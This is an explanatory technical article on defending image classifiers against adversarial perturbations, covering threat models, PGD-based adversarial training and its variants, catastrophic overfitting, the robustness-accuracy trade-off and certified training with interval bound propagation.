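# Robust training, data augmentation and invariant risk minimisation as defences against adversarial perturbations

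## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what can training do about it?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an input to cause a machine-learning model to make a mistake. In the standard case, the attacker changes each pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now mislabels it, often with high confidence. Object detectors and segmentation models have the same weakness, but most of the theory and benchmarks concern classifying small images.

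Training a model against an adversary is an older idea than deep learning. Bai, Luo and colleagues, in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, trace it to game-theoretic work from 2004 and 2005. Modern research starts with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" for the perturbed inputs. They used an optimiser to search for the smallest change that would alter a network's classification of an image, and the search succeeded on every image they tried.

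Random noise reduces a classifier's accuracy much less than adversarial changes of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. The digits were hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to 0%.

The perturbations also carried over between models. The same researchers trained networks on separate halves of MNIST, then tested one network on perturbed digits made for the other. The network misclassified 5.9% of them. Enlarging the perturbations by more than half raised the error rate to 43%, while random noise of that larger size produced an error rate under 3%. So the flaw is partly a property of the task and the training method, and an attacker can exploit it without access to the target network.

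### Ordinary training

A classifier takes an input x, gives each class a score, and predicts the class with the highest score. For CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, x is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1 (one each for red, green and blue at every pixel). A loss function L(θ, x, y), where θ is the model's weights, compares the scores with the correct label y. The loss is near zero when the correct class scores far above the others, and large when a wrong class scores far above the correct one.

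Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the θ that minimises the average loss on the training examples. That average does not include the points around each example, so a model can have a low loss on every photograph in the training set, and on every new photograph from the same source, and still have a very high loss at points very close to each of them.

### Threat models

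Before anyone can say that a model resists attack, they have to say which attacks. A threat model states which changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. The usual way to limit the changes is to measure the perturbation δ with a norm and cap it at a number called epsilon (ε). Three norms recur:

- The l-infinity norm is the largest single change. Under an l-infinity limit the attacker may alter every one of the 3,072 numbers at once, each by up to ε.
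- The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so a large change in one place leaves less for the others.
- The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. An attacker with an l1 budget does best by spending it on a few sensitive pixels.

The set of perturbations within the limit is called a ball, although the l-infinity ball is shaped like a box. Researchers normally also require the perturbed image to be valid, with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

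The common budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the l-infinity budget is usually 4/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 is eight steps on that scale. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that researchers choose these limits so that the true label should stay the same everywhere inside the ball. It also concedes that resistance to small norm-bounded changes is necessary but not sufficient. A real attacker can rotate the picture or shift its colours, and either change may be large in all three norms.

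A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, weights and gradients. A black-box attacker, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use the term in *Adversarial Training*, can only submit inputs and read the outputs. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against attackers who lacked its weights. Most research on defences assumes the white-box case, which is sensible because a defence that depends on secret weights fails when they leak.

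### A linear example

The simplest model that shows why so small a change can matter is one with no hidden layers. It multiplies each of the 3,072 inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01.

The attacker may change each input by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. Where the weight is positive and the attacker wants a lower score, they lower the input, and where the weight is negative they raise it. Every one of these changes pushes the score in the same direction, by 0.01 × 0.031 = 0.00031. There are 3,072 of them:

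3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

No pixel value has moved by more than about 3% of its range, and the score has moved by 0.96. A picture with a score of +0.9, safely a cat, becomes a dog at −0.06. (Pixels that are already fully dark or fully bright have no room to move in one direction, so on a real image the shift would be somewhat smaller.)

If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is 0.01 × 0.031 × √3,072, or about 0.017. This is about 55 times smaller than the attacker's shift, which is why a classifier can remain accurate under heavy random noise but fail under a faint adversarial perturbation.

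The choice of norm also affects how far an attacker can move a linear score. The maximum is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values for an l-infinity budget, ε times their Euclidean length for l2, and ε times the largest absolute weight for l1. With an l2 budget of 0.5, the same model's score moves by at most 0.28.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They observed that the shift grows with the number of inputs even if the largest change to any one input stays fixed. An image with twice the height and width has four times as many inputs, so with weights of the same size the attacker's shift would be 3.9. On a real linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, a perturbation of 0.25 per pixel raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

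Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly. This suggested an attack that needs very little computation, the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once, then moves each pixel by ε in the direction that the gradient indicates will raise the loss. An ε of 0.007 was enough to change the label given by GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time.

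The linear account of deep networks has not held up in its literal form. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the exact linear pieces that make up a network and found that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie on different pieces. The network was also more non-linear along the attack direction than along a random one. So the sum above gives only an intuition for deep networks, although it is a proof for linear models. The point about dimension still holds: thousands of tiny changes can add up when the gradient is used to coordinate them.

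### The robust loss

If the trouble is that ERM ignores the neighbourhood of each example, the direct remedy is to put the neighbourhood into the loss. The robust loss of an example is the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause:

robust loss = max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Mądry and colleagues made this the objective of training. The attacker picks δ to maximise the loss, and training adjusts θ to minimise the average of those worst-case losses. If the robust loss of an example is low enough, no allowed attack on it succeeds, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, which is a much stronger property than resisting a list of known attacks.

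For the linear model, the maximum is the ordinary loss computed after subtracting 0.96 from the score, because every commonly used loss falls as the score moves further to the correct side of zero. When the correct answer is "cat", the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−score)), so the picture with a score of 0.9 has an ordinary loss of 0.34 and a robust loss of 0.73.

A deep network allows no such shortcut. Most networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If we fix which units are on and which are off, the network is linear and the maximum is easy to find. But a perturbation can switch units, and n units have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their solver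 avoided checking most of the patterns and handled networks with 300 ReLUs, which have up to about 10⁹⁰ patterns. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard.

Those theorems cover the worst case, and the networks people train are somewhat easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows the current limits in a test on six small convolutional networks trained to be easy to verify. The verifier that won the competition had 1,000 seconds per test image to determine whether any allowed perturbation changes the network's answer. It ran out of time on 5% of the images across all six networks, and on 14.33% for the worst network,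 a CIFAR-10 model with a perturbation limit of only 2/255. Training needs an answer for every example many times over, each within a fraction of a second, so it can't compute the exact maximum.

That leaves estimates from below and bounds from above. The standard estimate from below is projected gradient descent (PGD), which applies the gradient-sign idea repeatedly. It starts at a random point in the ball and takes a small step that raises the loss. If the step leaves the ball, PGD moves back to the nearest point inside, and then it steps again:

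next x = Project( x + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

Here α is the step size and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This procedure is not guaranteed to find the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers far above the rest. This is decent evidence that gradient-based attackers will not do much better, though there could still be an isolated, higher maximum that gradients fail to reach.

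### Three kinds of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a named set of attacks. Certified accuracy is the share it provably classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation.

A network's accuracy under a perfect attacker lies between its certified accuracy and its robust accuracy. Robust accuracy can be too high, because a stronger attack might succeed where the one used in the test failed. Certified accuracy can be too low, because a proof method can fail on an image that is in fact safe. The gap can be wide. The network whose proofs timed out on 14.33% of images has a clean accuracy of 85.37% and a certified accuracy of 60.28%. Any of the unresolved images may be safe, so its accuracy under a perfect attacker could be anywhere from 60% to nearly 75%.

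Because robust accuracy depends on the attack, researchers needed a common one. The usual choice for image classifiers is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune, which *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by how well they withstand it and any stronger attack on record. Three of its entries for CIFAR-10, at an l-infinity limit of 8/255, show the size of the problem and how far training has moved it (figures as of April 2026):

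| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Top of the leaderboard | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The ordinarily trained network classifies about 19 in 20 images correctly, and none under attack. The best entry recovers most of that loss but still misclassifies a quarter of the attacked images, on a dataset with only ten classes. The two networks' accuracies on clean images look close here, but *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, found that the gap is still substantial, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

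### Three families of training method

Adversarial training and certified training change the loss. Both replace some or all of the ordinary loss with an estimate of the robust loss, which adversarial training gets from an attack and certified training gets from a provable upper bound. Data augmentation changes the data by adding altered copies of the training examples or new examples from a generative model. Invariant learning, whose best-known form is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), changes which features the model may use. It compares data from several sources and discourages the model from relying on any feature whose link to the label varies between them.

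Only the loss-based family includes the attacker's maximum in its training objective. An augmented dataset may not contain anything close to the worst perturbation, and in the linear example random changes had nowhere near the same effect. IRM was designed without an attacker in mind, to produce models that keep working when the data come from a new hospital or a new camera. Whether it also helps against a change of 8/255 chosen by an adversary is an empirical question.

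## How does training on attacked examples work, and what does it cost?

Adversarial training puts the PGD attack inside the training loop. Before the network learns from a photograph, the attack perturbs the photograph to raise the loss of the network as it stands at that moment. The network then learns from the perturbed version, with the original label. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

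min over θ of the average, over training examples, of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The term in brackets is the robust loss defined earlier. The statistician Abraham Wald worked on problems of this form in the 1930s and 1940s. The main new contribution in 2017 was evidence that deep networks trained this way can resist attack.

### One training step

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues allowed perturbations of up to 8/255 and gave the attack seven steps of 2/255 each. The attack could therefore change a colour value of 100, on the scale from 0 to 255, to anything between 92 and 108.

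1. The attack starts at a random point in the ball. Suppose this value starts at 105.
2. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value. If the gradient here is positive, a higher value means a higher loss, so the attack adds 2 and reaches 107. Only the sign of the gradient matters, not its size.
3. A second step upwards would give 109, which is outside the ball, so the projection puts the value back to 108.
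4. The attack repeats this until it has taken seven steps. All 3,072 values move at once, and the attack recomputes the gradient at each new point, so a value that went up at first may later come down.
5. The optimiser computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, at the perturbed images, and updates the weights.

Each perturbation is computed for the network's current weights, so it is out of date once they are updated. The next time the image comes up, the attack starts from a new random point, so Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in running several attacks per image within one training step.

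Each attack step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so an update with seven attack steps takes about eight times as much computation as an ordinary update. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, say the slowdown is usually more than tenfold.

### Why the gradient at the worst point will do

Step 5 treats the perturbation as a constant, although the worst perturbation changes with the weights. One might expect the gradient of the robust loss to include a term for that change.

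A result in optimisation called Danskin's theorem shows that it needn't. Write δ* for the perturbation that maximises the loss at the current weights. If δ* is unique and the loss is smooth enough, then

gradient of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ] with respect to θ = gradient of L(θ, x + δ*, y) with respect to θ, with δ* held fixed

This is because δ* already maximises the loss within the ball. A tiny shift in δ* either leaves the loss unchanged to first order or takes δ* out of the ball. So to first order, changing the weights affects the loss only directly, not by moving δ*.

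Deep networks break both conditions. ReLUs put kinks in the loss, although training almost never lands exactly on one. More seriously, PGD finds a local maximum, which may not be the highest. Mądry and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to a smaller region in which the loss is highest at the point PGD found. The update then lowers the worst loss in that region, but the loss elsewhere in the ball could still be higher. The theorem therefore makes the method reasonable but doesn't guarantee that it works. In their experiments, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily with this method.

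For a linear classifier there is no such gap, because the inner maximum is exact. Call the score the margin when it is counted as positive on the correct side of zero. The worst perturbation lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values (their l1 norm), so the robust logistic loss is

log(1 + e^−(margin − ε‖w‖₁))

With 3,072 weights of ±0.01 and ε at 8/255, the attack lowers the margin by 0.96, as computed earlier. An image's margin falls from 1.2 to 0.24, and its loss rises from 0.26 to 0.58. The slope of the logistic loss, which scales the image's effect on the weights, nearly doubles in size from 0.23 to 0.44. An image that ordinary training has almost fitted therefore still has a lot of influence.

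The derivative for a single weight wᵢ shows what kind of model comes out. With labels y = +1 and −1, it is

−s · (y·xᵢ − ε·sign(wᵢ))

where s is the slope just mentioned. Perturbing the input first and then differentiating with the perturbation held fixed gives the same expression, as Danskin's theorem requires. A positive weight grows only if its feature agrees with the label by more than ε on average (examples with a larger slope count for more). If the feature's agreement is weaker than that, the weight shrinks to zero. In other words, adversarial training of a linear model throws away every feature that the attacker has the budget to reverse.

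### What the training achieved

Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide residual network on CIFAR-10 in three ways and attacked each version with perturbations limited to 8/255. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an attack that takes a single full-size step.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
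| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised robust accuracy from almost zero to nearly 50%, but lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. In a narrower network, clean accuracy fell further, from 92.7% to 79.4%, and robust accuracy reached only 43.7%. This is probably because a boundary that keeps the whole box around each point on the correct side has to be more complicated than one that only separates the points. On MNIST, the smallest networks predicted the same digit for every image after PGD training, although ordinary training of the same networks worked.

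The MNIST network that did learn was small enough to inspect, and it used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer. Each had become a threshold that sets faint pixels to zero, so a small change to a pixel well below the threshold has no effect. Mądry and colleagues then built features like these into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and a simple PGD attack fooled that network on every test image.

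### Variants of the loss

Plain adversarial training learns only from attacked images, and it has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang and colleagues started from an identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share of clean inputs that the model gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across. For the PGD-trained network above, natural error is 12.7% and boundary error, measured with a 20-step attack, is at least 41.5%.

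Their method, TRADES, has one term for each kind of error:

loss = CE(f(x), y) + β · max KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ), over all x′ within ε of x

CE is the cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss, and f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. Suppose a network gives a clean cat picture a 90% probability of "cat" and 10% of "dog", and the attack shifts these to 60% and 40%. The cross-entropy is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With β at 6, a common choice, the total loss is 1.46, nearly all of it from the divergence term.

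The attack also has a new objective, which is to find the x′ whose output differs most from the clean output, whether or not the label changes. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at x, so Zhang and colleagues start the attack from x plus a little random noise.

They measured the effect of β on CIFAR-10 using a ResNet-18, a standard network of moderate size. At β = 0.1, the network had 91.31% clean accuracy and 26.53% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack. Raising β to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18. Going from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raised robust accuracy by only 6. On MNIST, clean accuracy hardly fell, staying above 99% throughout. The theory behind the loss covers two classes, and the ten-class version extends it by analogy. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust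 Classifier Training*, still use TRADES, with ten attack steps of 2/255. They also observe that every competitive model on RobustBench relies on adversarial training, although that is partly because the leaderboard excludes defences that depend on randomness or optimisation at test time.

**MART** treats training images differently according to how well the network already classifies them. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, point out that an adversarial example only makes sense for an image that the network gets right to begin with. If it already calls the cat a dog, there is nothing for the attacker to do. Their loss is

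loss = BCE(f(x′), y) + λ · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ) · (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the network gives the correct class on the clean image. BCE is the cross-entropy on the attacked image plus a penalty, −log(1 − q), where q is the probability of the strongest wrong class. The factor 1 − p makes the stability term count for little on an image with p at 0.95 and for 16 times as much on one with p at 0.2.

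**Adversarial weight perturbation** attacks the weights as well as the images. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) begins from a very large gap between training and test performance. After 200 epochs (passes through the training data), an adversarially trained network resisted attack on 84% of its training images but only 43% of test images. The gap went along with sharpness, meaning that a small change to the weights caused a large rise in the loss. So the method minimises the loss at the worst nearby weights:

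min over w of max over v of [ average robust loss at weights w + v ], with ‖v‖ ≤ γ‖w‖ in every layer

In practice γ is about 0.005, so v can be up to half a percent of the size of each layer's weights. Training first attacks the images as usual. It then moves the weights one step in the direction that raises the loss of the whole batch, computes the update at those shifted weights, and subtracts the shift. This adds about 8% to the training time. Random shifts of the same size had almost no effect.

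The same paper compared all of these on one architecture, a wide residual network with 34 layers, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Loss | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, with weight perturbation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.07% | 56.10% | 52.60% | 54.04% |
| TRADES | 84.65% | 56.33% | 53.08% | 56.17% |
| MART | 84.17% | 58.56% | 51.10% | 54.23% |

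MART looks best under PGD and worst under AutoAttack, so its advantage over the other two was an advantage against one kind of attack. TRADES beats plain adversarial training by half a point, which isn't much for a new loss. Weight perturbation adds between 1.4 and 3.1 points to each, under the stronger attack. (The figures are for each method's best checkpoint, chosen by its test results, which flatters all of them a little.)

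It is less clear how much of that gain comes from flatness itself. Robust accuracy on test images tends to decline late in adversarial training, which is called robust overfitting. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes the benefit mainly to suppressing this decline, and finds that larger weight perturbations lower robustness. The 2020 results for a smaller network mostly fit this explanation. Weight perturbation was ahead by about ten points at the end of training, 54.73% to 44.44%. The lead was 2.6 points when comparing each run's best checkpoint, so stopping early would have recovered most of the difference.

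**The decoupled KL loss** came out of a closer look at the divergence in TRADES. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, proved that it is equivalent to the sum of two simpler losses. Let a and b be the network's raw scores for the clean and the attacked image, and p and q the probabilities that those scores give. Then KL(p ‖ q) has the same gradients as

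¼ Σⱼ Σₖ pⱼpₖ · [ (aⱼ − aₖ) − (bⱼ − bₖ) ]² − Σⱼ pⱼ log qⱼ

if one treats b and the weights pⱼpₖ as constants in the first part and p as a constant in the second. The first part is a weighted squared error, which compares how far apart each pair of classes is in the two sets of scores. The second is a cross-entropy that uses the clean prediction as a soft label. To check the first part, differentiate it with respect to aₖ. The result is Σⱼ pⱼpₖ[(aₖ − aⱼ) − (bₖ − bⱼ)], which is what the KL divergence gives.

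Splitting the loss up shows two weaknesses. First, the squared error adjusts the scores on only one side, the clean one. In distillation, where a student network learns from a frozen teacher, that side is the teacher's, so the squared error has no effect. Second, the weights pⱼpₖ come from a single prediction. If the network is 99% sure of one class, every product is below 0.01 and the term nearly disappears. Cui and colleagues' improved version, IKL, lets the squared error adjust both sides and adds information about the class as a whole, so that images of the same class are treated more consistently.

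### Cheap training and its sudden failure

Cutting the attack to one step reduces the computation to about twice that of ordinary training, but the resulting network can fail against multi-step attacks. In Mądry and colleagues' table of three networks, the one trained on one-step FGSM examples correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM-perturbed images but 0.0% of PGD-perturbed ones. It scored only 90.3% on clean images, although an attack should not make images easier to classify. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to label leaking, in which the one-step attack produces such a restricted set of perturbations that the network can overfit to them.

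Later work showed that this failure is abrupt and named it catastrophic overfitting. Single-step training often gives robustness close to that of multi-step training for many epochs, but then robustness against PGD drops to about zero within a few epochs. Accuracy against the training attack rises sharply at the same time, so someone who watches only the training loss won't notice the failure.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse almost batch by batch in a ResNet-18 at 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch, with most of the fall occurring within about 75 batches. In one interval of 100 batches, robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, and the cosine between the one-step attack's direction and PGD's direction fell from 0.82 to zero. The one-step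 attack no longer produced useful adversarial examples, so the network was in effect training on clean images.

Gradient descent does little to correct this collapse because the training loss is nearly flat between the robust and collapsed weights. Pan measured training loss and robustness along a straight line in weight space from a robust average of recent weights to the collapsed weights. The loss changed by at most 7.5% along the line, while robustness fell by 69 to 77%.

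The cosine gave only a brief warning of the collapse. It declined over 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell, too fast for a check once per epoch to catch reliably. A weak test also misses the collapse entirely. Robust accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% while the ten-step attack broke the network.

Most remedies change the attack. *SORA* (2026) groups them into methods that add randomness, methods that adapt the step size, and others that penalise abnormal perturbations or start the attack from perturbations found earlier in training. Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that a random start before the single step can prevent the collapse, but Pan notes that the failure has returned in a new form after each fix.

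Pan's remedy keeps a moving average of the weights during training and checks robustness on held-out images after each epoch. If robustness has dropped too far below its best value, training resets the weights to the average. The underlying single-step method uses extra terms to keep the outputs for clean and attacked images close. It collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none with it, and the networks trained with the reset reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, the method slightly beat the multi-step reference, 27.15% to 26.90%, with roughly half the computation.

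This is good evidence that the collapse is avoidable, but somewhat weaker evidence for Pan's explanation that undirected drift causes it. Plain single-step (FGSM) training collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in all three of Pan's runs, which seems too regular to be noise. Pan accepts that the drift has a consistent direction in plain FGSM training, and resetting the weights does not prevent the collapse in that case.

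Other recent work describes what the network has learned by the time it fails. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the failure to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a planted trigger pattern regardless of the rest of the image. The one-step perturbation would be the trigger, which fits the earlier observation that FGSM images were easier to classify than clean ones. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that the collapsed network had lost nearly all the features that several classes share. These accounts are compatible with Pan's, but none of them fully explains why training produces such a network.

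### Why clean accuracy falls

Faster hardware can make up for the extra computation, but the loss of clean accuracy may be inherent to the task. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a simple task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also many weak features, say 100, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.3·y and variance 1. Each weak feature alone predicts y poorly, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero and its sign is right 99.87% of the time. Ordinary training will therefore rely on the weak features.

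An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.6 can push each weak feature against the label, which moves its mean from 0.3 to −0.3. The sign of the weak features' average then matches the label 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.6 can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

A more sophisticated classifier can't avoid this problem. In 5% of clean cases, the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones usually indicate the right class. To be 99% accurate overall, a classifier may get at most a fifth of those conflicts wrong, so it has to follow the weak features in at least four out of five. The attack makes the other 95% of cases look exactly like these conflicts, so the classifier follows the weak features at the same rate there and is wrong each time it does. Its accuracy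 under attack is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. By the general theorem, a classifier with a clean error of δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ in this task, so 96% clean accuracy allows at most 76% robust accuracy. More data does not help, because the bound doesn't depend on the training set.

The derivative of the linear model's loss explains why adversarial training finds the robust solution here. The weak features agree with the label by 0.3 on average, less than the attacker's 0.6, so their weights go to zero. The strong feature agrees by 0.9, so it keeps its weight. Tsipras and colleagues saw something similar in linear models trained on MNIST digits, where the robust model gave no weight to features whose correlation with the label was below a certain threshold.

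Whether CIFAR-10 resembles this task is another matter, and there are two ways to argue that it doesn't.

One explanation is that the trade-off comes from having too little data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) argues that adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy even when a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, because a finite training set isn't enough to identify that classifier, and that the trade-off would disappear with unlimited data. It proposes robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels a pool of unlabelled images and a robust model then trains on both the original data and the pool. In the 2020 comparison of weight-perturbation methods, a network trained this way reached 89.69% clean accuracy and 59.53% under AutoAttack, against 84.65% and 53.08% for a larger network trained with TRADES and no extra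 data. Also in 2020, Yang and colleagues showed that the classes in standard image benchmarks are well separated, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust, at least on those images.

The other argument is about the definition of robust accuracy, which requires a classifier to give the original label everywhere in the ball, even where the true label changes. In Zhang and colleagues' example of a trade-off, the inputs lie on a line and the true label alternates every ε, so each input is within ε of a point in the other class. A perfect classifier has 0% natural error but 100% robust error, because its correct predictions at those nearby points count as errors.

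The same objection applies to Tsipras and colleagues' task, as a calculation shows. In a typical attacked input, the strong feature is +1 and the weak ones average −0.3. The strong feature favours the label +1 by 19 to 1, but the weak features favour −1 by e¹⁸ to 1, or about 66 million to 1. Someone who knew how the data were generated, but not that this input had been attacked, would say −1 with near certainty. Whether that answer is an error depends on whether the label belongs to the original input or the attacked one.

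The definition argument seems to me much weaker for photographs, because a change of 8/255 almost never turns a cat into a dog for a human viewer. It would matter more for larger perturbations or for images that are already ambiguous. One could test it by showing people the perturbed images that robust models get "wrong". The model is at fault if people keep the original label, and otherwise the definition is.

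To test whether limited data causes the gap in clean accuracy, one would train ordinary and robust models on increasing numbers of real images from the same source, keeping the architecture and ε fixed. The gap should close if data is the bottleneck, but level off above zero if the task is like Tsipras and colleagues' construction. Their own experiment points towards the second outcome. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, but the benefit shrank as the training set grew, and eventually adversarial training reduced accuracy. However, that experiment stopped at the size of the standard datasets, while the self-training result used more data. The gap has kept shrinking since, with larger models and more data. I think this favours limited data as the explanation for most of the gap on CIFAR-10, though model size and data have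 usually grown together, and a small inherent gap could remain.

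## How can training produce a network whose robustness can be proved?

PGD can miss the worst point in the ball. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example with a handwritten 8. They ran PGD for 200 steps from each of ten random starts, allowing changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, and the network still classified the worst image they found as an 8. An exhaustive search of the same ball found an image that the network classified as a 2.

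Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that the loss at an attacked point is only a lower bound on the robust loss, so lowering it guarantees nothing about the robust loss. Certified training minimises an upper bound instead. If that bound is 0.2, no allowed perturbation can cause a loss above 0.2.

### The verified loss

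The upper bound on the loss comes from bounds on the network's outputs. The margin against a wrong class is the correct class's score minus the wrong class's score, and the network classifies the image correctly when every margin is positive. Suppose a procedure gives, for each wrong class i, a lower bound mᵢ on the margin that holds everywhere in the ball. If every mᵢ is positive, the network is provably robust on this image.

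Cross-entropy depends only on the margins, and it falls as they rise. Putting the lower bounds in place of the margins therefore gives a loss at least as high as the robust loss:

verified loss = log(1 + Σᵢ e^(−mᵢ))

adversarial loss ≤ robust loss ≤ verified loss

If the procedure that produces the mᵢ is differentiable, training can minimise the verified loss by ordinary gradient descent.

### Interval bound propagation

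The simplest such procedure is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a range for every number in the network, one layer at a time. Each input's range has the pixel value as its centre and ε as its radius. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns the centres μ and radii r into

new μ = Wμ + b

new r = |W|r

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The radius formula assumes that every input moves in whichever direction shifts the sum furthest, exactly as in the attack on a linear model. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so it is enough to apply the ReLU to both ends of the range: [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

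Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes about as much computation as two forward passes. On a small MNIST network, IBP training took Gowal and colleagues 3.5 seconds per epoch, compared with 1.5 for ordinary training and 8.5 for adversarial training with seven attack steps.

The weakness of IBP already appears in a network with two inputs and two hidden units, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The margin is the sum of the two units minus 1.7. At the input (1, 0) both units equal 1, so the clean margin is 0.3. With ε at 0.1, IBP proceeds as follows:

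1. The inputs have centres 1 and 0, and both have radius 0.1.
2. x₁ − x₂ has centre 1 and radius 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so it lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The same goes for x₁ + x₂.
3. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged.
4. The margin has centre 1 + 1 − 1.7 = 0.3 and radius 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so its lower bound is −0.1.

IBP can't certify this input, even though the network is robust there. A margin of −0.1 would require both units to equal 0.8 at the same time. The first unit reaches 0.8 only when x₂ is +0.1, and the second only when x₂ is −0.1. IBP computes a separate range for each unit, so it can't rule out this impossible combination.

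Linear bounds avoid the problem by keeping each unit as a formula in the inputs. Both units stay on throughout the ball, so

margin = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) − 1.7 = 2x₁ − 1.7

x₂ cancels, and the minimum is at x₁ = 0.9, where the margin is +0.1. This is the true minimum. If there are only two classes, the clean loss is 0.554, the robust loss is 0.644, and the verified loss is 0.744 with IBP but 0.644 with linear bounds.

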